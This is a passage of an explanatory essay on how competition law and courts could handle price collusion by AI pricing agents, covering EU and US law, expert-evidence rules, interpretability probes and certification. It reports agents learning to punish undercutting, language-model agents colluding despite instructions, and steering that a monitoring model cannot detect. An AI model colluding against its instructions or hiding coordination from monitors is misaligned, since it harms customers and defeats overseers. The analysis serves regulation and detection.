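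A firm that uses a pricing agent could defend itself in a similar way. Suppose a rival's employee sent the firm a list of planned prices. The firm could show that it finished training the agent before the list arrived, that nobody changed the agent afterwards, and that the agent's inputs did not include the list. This would be good evidence that the list did not affect the firm's prices, and the firm would not have to prove anything about how the agent responds to price cuts.

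Coordination is much harder for an authority to prove without evidence of contact. In 1984 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that forty producers of wood pulp had coordinated their prices. Its main evidence was that they had announced the same prices at about the same time. The European Court of Justice annulled the finding on announced prices in *A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), usually called Wood Pulp. It held that parallel conduct proves coordination only if coordination is the only plausible explanation.

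Two experts appointed by the court thought that the normal working of the market was a more plausible explanation. Producers learned each other's prices from buyers within days or even hours. Market shares also changed, which suggested that the producers were still competing. The experts thought nobody cut prices in 1975 and 1976, when unsold stocks were rising, because each producer knew that its competitors would match a cut and that all of them would then earn less.

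An economist might call that expected response a punishment, but in Wood Pulp it supported the defence. Finding a similar response in a pricing agent would not show that two firms had coordinated in the legal sense.

### European law on tacit coordination

Article 102 of the treaty can apply without an agreement or any contact. It prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, and several firms can hold such a position together through tacit coordination. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), issued in September, list four relevant factors:

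- The firms can reach a common understanding of how to coordinate.
- Each can tell whether the others are keeping to it.
- A credible deterrent makes it unattractive to depart from it.
- Neither outside competitors nor customers can undermine it.

The Commission expects algorithms to help with the first two. It says algorithms from online platforms or other third parties may make tacit coordination easier even between dissimilar firms, and AI may let firms observe one another in markets that used to be less transparent. It has rarely applied Article 102 to tacit coordination, but says wider use of algorithms may lead to more findings of this kind.

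A punishment rule would be direct evidence of the third factor. The Commission does not have to prove that anyone made a threat or carried one out, only that a credible deterrent exists. The prospect of returning to normal competition may be enough. An examiner could therefore provide useful evidence by forcing an undercut in a simulated market, even if none had happened in the real one.

The parties might still disagree about how strong the deterrent has to be. The Commission says the consequences must convince firms that it is in their best interest not to depart. If the agents resembled those that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited, a defendant would point out that an elaborate enough plan could still make departing profitable. The Commission could reply that hardly any firm would find such a plan. That seems the better argument, because a deterrent depends on what firms expect to happen.

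Dominance is lawful, so the Commission would have to prove an abuse as well as collective dominance. The guidelines cover abuses that exclude competitors, such as pricing below cost to drive them out. The Commission says that the same principles for assessing dominance apply to excessive prices, but the guidelines contain no test for when a price is excessive.

### California's law on shared algorithms

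Some American states have passed laws aimed at pricing software. Since 1 January 2026, California Business and Professions Code *§ 16729* (2025) has prohibited using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bars users and distributors of such an algorithm from coercing others into adopting its recommendations. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* explains that the term covers any method used by two or more persons that relies on competitor data to recommend, set or influence prices. The definition does not require the data to be confidential.

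Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) reports that California's bill originally aimed to prohibit pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, but the final law omitted this ban. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, conclude that the law prohibits the same conduct as before but makes it easier to bring a case. They add that other states and cities, including New York, have concentrated on housing rents.

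Under the new rule, a complaint does not have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action, according to the California Legislature's *AB 325* analysis. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* says that federal complaints must allege such facts. The Third Circuit required only a plausible claim, so the difference between California and federal law may depend on which federal court hears the case. The difference matters for pricing agents because a plaintiff usually can't examine a firm's agent until a court has allowed the complaint to proceed.

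Alston & Bird (2025) reports that a companion law increased the maximum criminal penalty for companies to $6 million and created civil penalties of up to $1 million in cases that state enforcers bring.

### Two firms with separate agents and no contact

Suppose two firms compete in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues simulated. Each develops its own agent, which learns by setting prices in the market. The firms share no supplier and have no contact. Both agents settle on a price of 1.78, about 21 percent above the Nash price of 1.47. Customers sue, and a competition authority investigates.

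On these facts, a claim under section 1 would probably fail at the start. The customers have evidence of parallel high prices in a market with two sellers, but none of an agreement. Article 101 would probably not apply either, because the firms had no contact and there is another plausible explanation for the prices. California's law would not help the customers, since they would have to prove a conspiracy or coercion. Two separately developed agents also might not count as a common algorithm.

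If an examiner forced one agent to undercut the other for a round, and the other's response made the cut unprofitable, that would be strong evidence of a punishment scheme. But under section 1 it could help the defendants, because each firm would have its own reason to keep its price at 1.78, and so neither would seem to be acting against its interests. In Europe, the same evidence would support the kind of explanation that the experts gave in Wood Pulp.

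The examination would help the customers more if it revealed signs of contact between the firms. For example, the firms might claim that they trained their agents separately, but the examiner might find that the agents coordinated from their first day in the market. Frozen Q-learning agents mostly fail to coordinate with partners they did not train with, so immediate coordination between such agents would suggest that the firms had shared a policy or trained the agents together. The inference would be weaker for language models, because those that Fish and colleagues tested charged high prices without any training in the market.

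What the firms' employees knew could matter too. If one firm's engineers discovered that their agent punished undercutting and told the other firm, the customers would have evidence of communication. If the engineers kept the discovery to themselves and the firm kept using the agent, it would knowingly benefit from the punishment, but American courts would probably still treat this as conscious parallelism.

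If the examiner instead proves that neither agent punishes price cuts, this might help the defendants less than they expect. Each agent could have earned about 10 percent more per round by undercutting the other, and the risk of retaliation no longer explains why it didn't. Giving up that gain looks more like conduct against a firm's own interests, which is a plus factor. The defendants could answer that their agents had learned badly, and they would want training records to support this. They would probably still win, because the customers have no evidence of an agreement, but they would have lost a good explanation for their prices.

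Proof that the agents have no coordination strategy would not help the defendants either if the customers found emails in which the firms agreed to charge 1.78, because an agreement can be illegal even if no agent enforces it. The Third Circuit quoted a 1942 Supreme Court ruling that prices are fixed "when they are agreed upon", whether or not the firms always keep to them.

A defendant has more reason to prove that its agent has no coordination strategy under Article 102, where it could argue that nothing deters either firm from cutting its price. But it would have to show this for the whole firm, because managers who watched the market could still retaliate by overriding or retraining the agent.

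Proof of absence would also be useful if the customers alleged that the firms had agreed on prices and built their agents to punish cheating. The defendant could use it to attack the second part of the claim directly. If the firms had been in contact, the defendant would want to prove the narrower claim that its agent never used any information they exchanged.

The burden of proof determines how strong this evidence has to be. If the other side has the burden, the defendant only has to raise enough doubt. Even if the defendant had to show that its agent more likely than not had no coordination strategy, a fairly good detector might be enough, since a negative result can lower even a 90 percent prior probability of a strategy to 48 percent. Courts do not decide cases by formula, but the example shows that a defendant could meet the civil standard when its agent was still almost as likely as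 not to have a coordination strategy.

A defendant that wants to use its agent's policy to clear its name would be safer giving it to the authority in confidence than publishing it. Publication would show its rival how the agent would respond to every price. That might make coordination easier, and could itself count as revealing future conduct to a competitor.

### Whether the law should cover learned coordination

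Lawyers disagreed about whether the law should punish tacit collusion long before pricing agents existed. In 1962 Donald Turner, who later led the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that courts should not punish firms merely for taking their rivals' likely responses into account. He reasoned that a court could not sensibly order a firm to ignore those responses, since any rational seller considers them. In 1969 Richard Posner, later a federal judge, replied that firms choose to keep their prices high, and that the law could treat tacit collusion as a form of agreement.

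Pricing agents strengthen Posner's side in some ways. Customers lose the same amount whether people or programs keep the price high. The Third Circuit points out that coordination without communication used to be difficult because firms had to rely on ambiguous signals, and it thinks AI can remove much of that difficulty. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 325* (2025) analysis describes algorithmic price-fixing as more efficient than older methods and even harder to detect and prove. If agents can coordinate without an agreement, a law that covers only agreements won't cover the resulting harm, however good the investigators are.

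Turner's objection about remedies is also weaker for agents. A court can't remove a manager's expectations, but it can order a firm to retrain an agent, restrict its inputs or replace it. Joseph Harrington's 2018 proposal to prohibit certain pricing algorithms relied on this difference.

The best argument against extending the law is that a firm might break the extended law without knowing. A firm that tells its agent to maximise profit has done nothing unusual, and may have no practical way to find out what the agent has learned. Honest firms also need to respond to their rivals. In the Las Vegas case, the Ninth Circuit warned against requiring a business to ignore information just because its competitors have it too. In the Atlantic City case, the International Center for Law & Economics asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using spreadsheets with the same pricing formula.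 The Third Circuit thought this oversimplified the allegations, but the question would be harder to answer if the law no longer required an agreement.

Another risk is that an authority penalises ordinary competition by mistaking a matching price cut for punishment. Competitive firms also lower their prices when a rival does, so the authority would need good estimates of demand and costs to tell competition from punishment in a real market.

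A reasonable compromise would require the authority to prove that an agent effectively punishes price cuts, and let the firm change the agent before facing a fine. The firm would then know what was wrong, and the authority would have to prove that a strategy was present, which is usually easier than proving that it was absent. Such a law would still miss high prices that do not depend on punishment. Legislators could instead require every firm to prove that its agent has no coordination strategy, but with current methods only firms with very simple agents could comply.

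## Whether interpretability evidence would stand up in court

Before a jury can hear an expert testify that an agent has no coordination strategy, a judge has to decide whether the expert's method is reliable enough. In US federal courts, the test is Federal Rule of Evidence 702. Its current text, in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), requires the party calling the expert to show that each of these is more likely than not:

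- The expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury.
- The testimony is based on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- The expert applied those principles and methods reliably to the facts of the case.

The words "more likely than not" entered the rule in December 2023. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the evidence rules committee, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury.

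To assess reliability, judges can consider five factors from the Supreme Court's decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993): whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the scientific community generally accepts it. No single factor is decisive. In Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), the Court extended this screening to all expert testimony.

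Courts admit most expert testimony, and the committee's notes on the rule from 2000 describe exclusion as the exception. The party calling the expert has to show that the method is reliable, not that the conclusion is correct, so two experts who contradict each other can both testify. However, a judge can exclude an opinion because one step is unreliable or because the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide.

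Under the notes to the 2023 amendment, forensic experts should not claim absolute certainty if their method is subjective, according to JD Supra, a legal analysis website. An expert who has read every row of a small agent's table could safely say that the agent never responds to its rival, but an expert who has interpreted only part of a large network could not.

EU competition proceedings have no equivalent of Rule 702. The European Commission investigates and decides cases itself, and the EU courts weigh evidence by how reliable they find it. A firm could therefore submit a new kind of analysis without first defending the method before a judge, but the Commission could give it little weight. The courts can appoint their own experts, as the European Court of Justice did in Wood Pulp. Court-appointed experts may suit a dispute about a neural network better than experts hired by each side.

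### The proposed rule on AI output

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on an AI tool, but it doesn't clearly cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). In a pricing case, a manager might testify that a chatbot had examined the firm's agent and found no collusion, or a technician might read out a probe's score without knowing how the probe works.

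Proposed Rule 707 would hold such output to the same requirements as an expert's opinion. The rule isn't in force and may never be. The committee published a draft in August 2025, received mixed comments, and decided in May 2026 to rewrite it and study it further. The U.S. Courts list of amendments approved for public comment in 2026 includes Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but not 707. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts any version more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

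The rewritten draft still gives some idea of how judges might approach this evidence. According to the note accompanying it in Furman's report, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced its output. If nobody can explain this, the judge should usually exclude the output, but an expert could overcome the problem by describing how the system was trained and showing, for example through validation studies, that it rarely errs. The judge should also consider whether the validation resembled the case at hand, what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access.

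Under this approach, a party could use a probe without explaining the whole network, but would need good test results on agents similar to the one in dispute.

### Four kinds of evidence and the Daubert factors

The table applies the five factors to evidence that an agent has no coordination strategy.

| Factor | Exhaustive policy audit | Regret audit | Circuit-level explanation | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
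| Testing | Anyone with the table can repeat it | Anyone with complete logs can repeat it | Others can test the components it names | Others can test it on labelled examples |
| Peer review and publication | Published for the 2020 market | Published, with tests in simulated markets | Published for game-playing networks | Published for language models |
| Error rate | None in the calculation, unknown for the market model | Chosen in advance, if the assumptions hold | Unknown for missed strategies | Known only for the cases tested |
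| Standards | No agreed definition of punishment | A set formula, but no agreed limit on regret | None for declaring a search complete | No agreed threshold |
| General acceptance | Calculation accepted, interpretation disputed | Regret is a standard measure, but a new test of collusion | Accepted for finding mechanisms, not for ruling them out | Widely used, but its meaning is disputed |

For a defendant, the important error rate is the share of real coordination strategies a method misses. An expert could truthfully testify that Mohsin and Rahman's best free-choice probe has a false-alarm rate of only 1 percent without mentioning that it misses more than half of collusion attempts.

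Judges would probably find the exhaustive audit easiest to admit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso released their code, settings, random seeds and trained tables, so an opposing expert could repeat every calculation. But a rival's ability to profit from an elaborate plan doesn't show that the agent lacks a punishment rule, and a judge might consider the gap between the calculations and that conclusion too wide. An expert presenting the audit could avoid this problem by testifying only to what the agent does in each situation and which price cuts lose money.

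The regret audit has the clearest error rate, but only under its assumptions. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* assumes, for instance, that a seller's cost per unit never changes. That may be reasonable for software, but not for petrol, whose wholesale price changes constantly. An expert could split the records into periods with stable costs, but each period would contain less data. A judge might also doubt that the audit helps the jury, because it measures whether prices were competitive, not whether the firms had an agreement. A defendant could still cite a passing result to argue that customers were not overcharged.

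A circuit-level explanation is easy to test when it makes a positive claim. If an expert testifies that a particular component lowers the price after an undercut, the other side can disable that component and check whether the price still falls. There is no such simple test for the claim that no component does this, so the expert would need to know how often the method misses a learned punishment. The expert could estimate this rate by examining a set of networks without being told which ones contain known punishments.

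Without such a trial, general acceptance would be of limited help. In Kumho, the Court remarked that acceptance within a field proves little if the field is unreliable, and gave astrology as an example. Interpretability is far more reliable than astrology, since researchers have used its explanations to predict what happens when they alter a network. But many of those researchers describe their explanations as partial, and an opposing lawyer would quote them. A computer-checked proof about the whole network would be much easier to defend, because the dispute would be about what the proof covers and whether it applies to the program the firm ran.

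Probes have measurable error rates, but these may not apply to the agent in dispute. A judge who followed the draft note would want the probe validated on pricing agents that had learned from profit. Published work can also contain simple mistakes. Cooney and colleagues could trace the apparent error in the 2025 deception probe's threshold because the code was public, and an expert who challenges a probe in court also needs access to its code.

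### Getting access to the right agent

An expert needs the agent's table or weights, its logs, and the code that prepares its inputs. The firm may object that these are trade secrets. Courts can restrict access to named experts, but the risk of exposure is one reason *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* gives for auditing sales data rather than inspecting source code. That audit also needs the probability the algorithm gave to each price, which ordinary sales records may not include. If the agent runs on a language model hosted by another company, the firm may not have the weights.

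The expert may also need the rival's agent. Frozen agents like those in the 2020 market mostly stop coordinating when they face an unfamiliar partner. A defendant's expert could therefore test an agent against a substitute and truthfully report nearly competitive prices, even if the agent coordinated with its real rival. But the rival's agent belongs to another company, which may be a co-defendant or not part of the case.

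The party offering the evidence must show that the preserved agent is the one that set the prices. This is a question of authenticity under Rule 901, and Furman's report describes the threshold as much lower than the one for reliability. The party can check this by feeding the agent the recorded inputs and seeing whether it produces the recorded prices. For a frozen agent, one mismatch shows that the agent, its inputs or the surrounding code has changed.

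A perfect match proves less, because if two agents in the 2020 market charged the same fixed prices for a year, the log confirms only one of the 225 rows in each table. Another version of either agent could match every recorded price but respond differently to an undercut, which is the behaviour in dispute. A cryptographic hash is a better safeguard. It is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The firm has to record the hash when it installs the agent, because a hash made after the lawsuit begins only identifies the file the firm chose to hand over.

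An agent that retrains every night for three years goes through about 1,100 versions. The expert would need saved copies of these versions, or the original code, data, settings and random seeds to rebuild them. An expert who tested only today's version would learn little about prices charged two years ago, since agents can lose or regain coordination as they learn. A court might penalise a firm that deleted old versions when it had a duty to keep them, but the penalty would not show what those versions did.

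### Paid experts and rival explanations

The firm that owns the agent will usually pay the expert who declares it harmless. Courts allow this, but under the notes to Rule 702, judges should consider whether the expert's opinion came from independent research or was developed for the lawsuit. They can also consider whether the expert is being as careful as in ordinary professional work. An expert will be more convincing if others tested the method before the dispute began.

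The firm can also choose which results the court sees. Suppose that its agent has a coordination strategy, and that the firm privately tries five detectors, each of which catches 45 percent of strategies and makes independent mistakes. The chance that at least one finds nothing is

1 − 0.45⁵ ≈ 98 percent.

The firm can then call the expert who used that detector. US procedure generally doesn't require a party to disclose the work of experts it doesn't call, so the opposing side may never learn about the other four tests. To prevent this, the two sides could agree on the tests, thresholds and positive controls before anyone examines the agent, or the judge could appoint a neutral expert.

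Two careful experts may explain the same agent differently. According to the U.S. Code notes, experts should account for obvious alternative explanations, but failing to rule out every possible one usually affects only the weight of their testimony. In a case about whether the tabular agents punish undercutting, two experts could show the jury the same graph, with one siding with Calvano and colleagues and the other with Lopes de Moraes and De Losso.

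A judge would probably admit both opinions and leave the jury to decide a question that specialists haven't settled. A rival explanation may be enough to defeat whichever side has the burden of proof, whether that is the plaintiff or a defendant who has to prove that there is no strategy. The jury could have a better basis for choosing if each expert had to predict, before the test, how the agent would respond to new price histories.

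### Certification before deployment

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by examining agents before firms use them. *Position* (2026), a conference paper by Matthew Riemer and colleagues, proposes this for language-model agents that write out their reasoning before making market decisions. Regulators would assume that such agents collude, and a firm would have to show otherwise by testing its agent in situations like those the agent will face.

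Riemer and colleagues tested agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, in a market closely modelled on the 2020 one. The agents tended to collude even when instructed not to. The researchers could also steer an agent's reasoning towards very collusive or very competitive behaviour, and another language model could not detect this from the written reasoning. They conclude that regulators cannot rely on what such agents write and have to test how the agents behave.

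They also respond to the objection that simulated markets are too simple. They argue that nobody can measure collusive profits in a real market where demand is unknown, and that real markets may make collusion easier because competitors are often stable and demand follows predictable seasons. But real markets can also have more firms and less certain demand, which make collusion harder. The simplicity of simulations is a problem for certification too, since an agent that competes in a simple simulation might collude elsewhere.

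Others object that people may lawfully coordinate without an agreement, so agents should be free to do the same. Riemer and colleagues answer that the law tolerates this among people only because it is hard for them to do and hard for courts to prevent. A 1988 ruling by Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, gives them some support. In a passage quoted in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, he wrote that courts allow firms to coordinate prices without an agreement because a workable remedy is almost impossible to devise, not because the pricing is desirable.

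Critics might also prefer to rely on monitoring and existing law, with penalties after the fact. Riemer and colleagues reply that penalties require an observable violation. That is a good argument when an agent's reasoning doesn't reveal coordination, but some of the models that Lee and Park tested did reveal it, and one priced close to the Nash level. A presumption that every such agent colludes would therefore burden some firms whose agents compete.

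The steering experiment points to a more serious weakness in the proposal. A firm could steer an agent towards competition, obtain a certificate, and then steer the agent away from competition without visibly changing its reasoning. The certificate would therefore have to cover the whole installed system, including the weights, instructions and any code that alters the activations. Inspectors would also have to check that the firm was still using that system.

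The choice of rivals for the test also matters, because an agent may coordinate only with the partner it trained with. Testing every combination would quickly become expensive. Fifty certified agents form 1,225 pairs, and updating one agent would require 49 new tests. Agents that keep learning would need retesting even if nobody updated them.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* suggests requiring algorithms to keep passing an audit of the prices they actually charge. The audit would test the current version of the agent against its real rivals, but only after customers had paid those prices. A regulator could reject agents that readily punish undercutting in simulations and audit the rest once they are in use. It could also require firms to keep complete logs, training records and a hash of every version. That would probably cost much less than the tests, and it would help an expert examine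 the agent in a later lawsuit even if the certificate turned out to be wrong.
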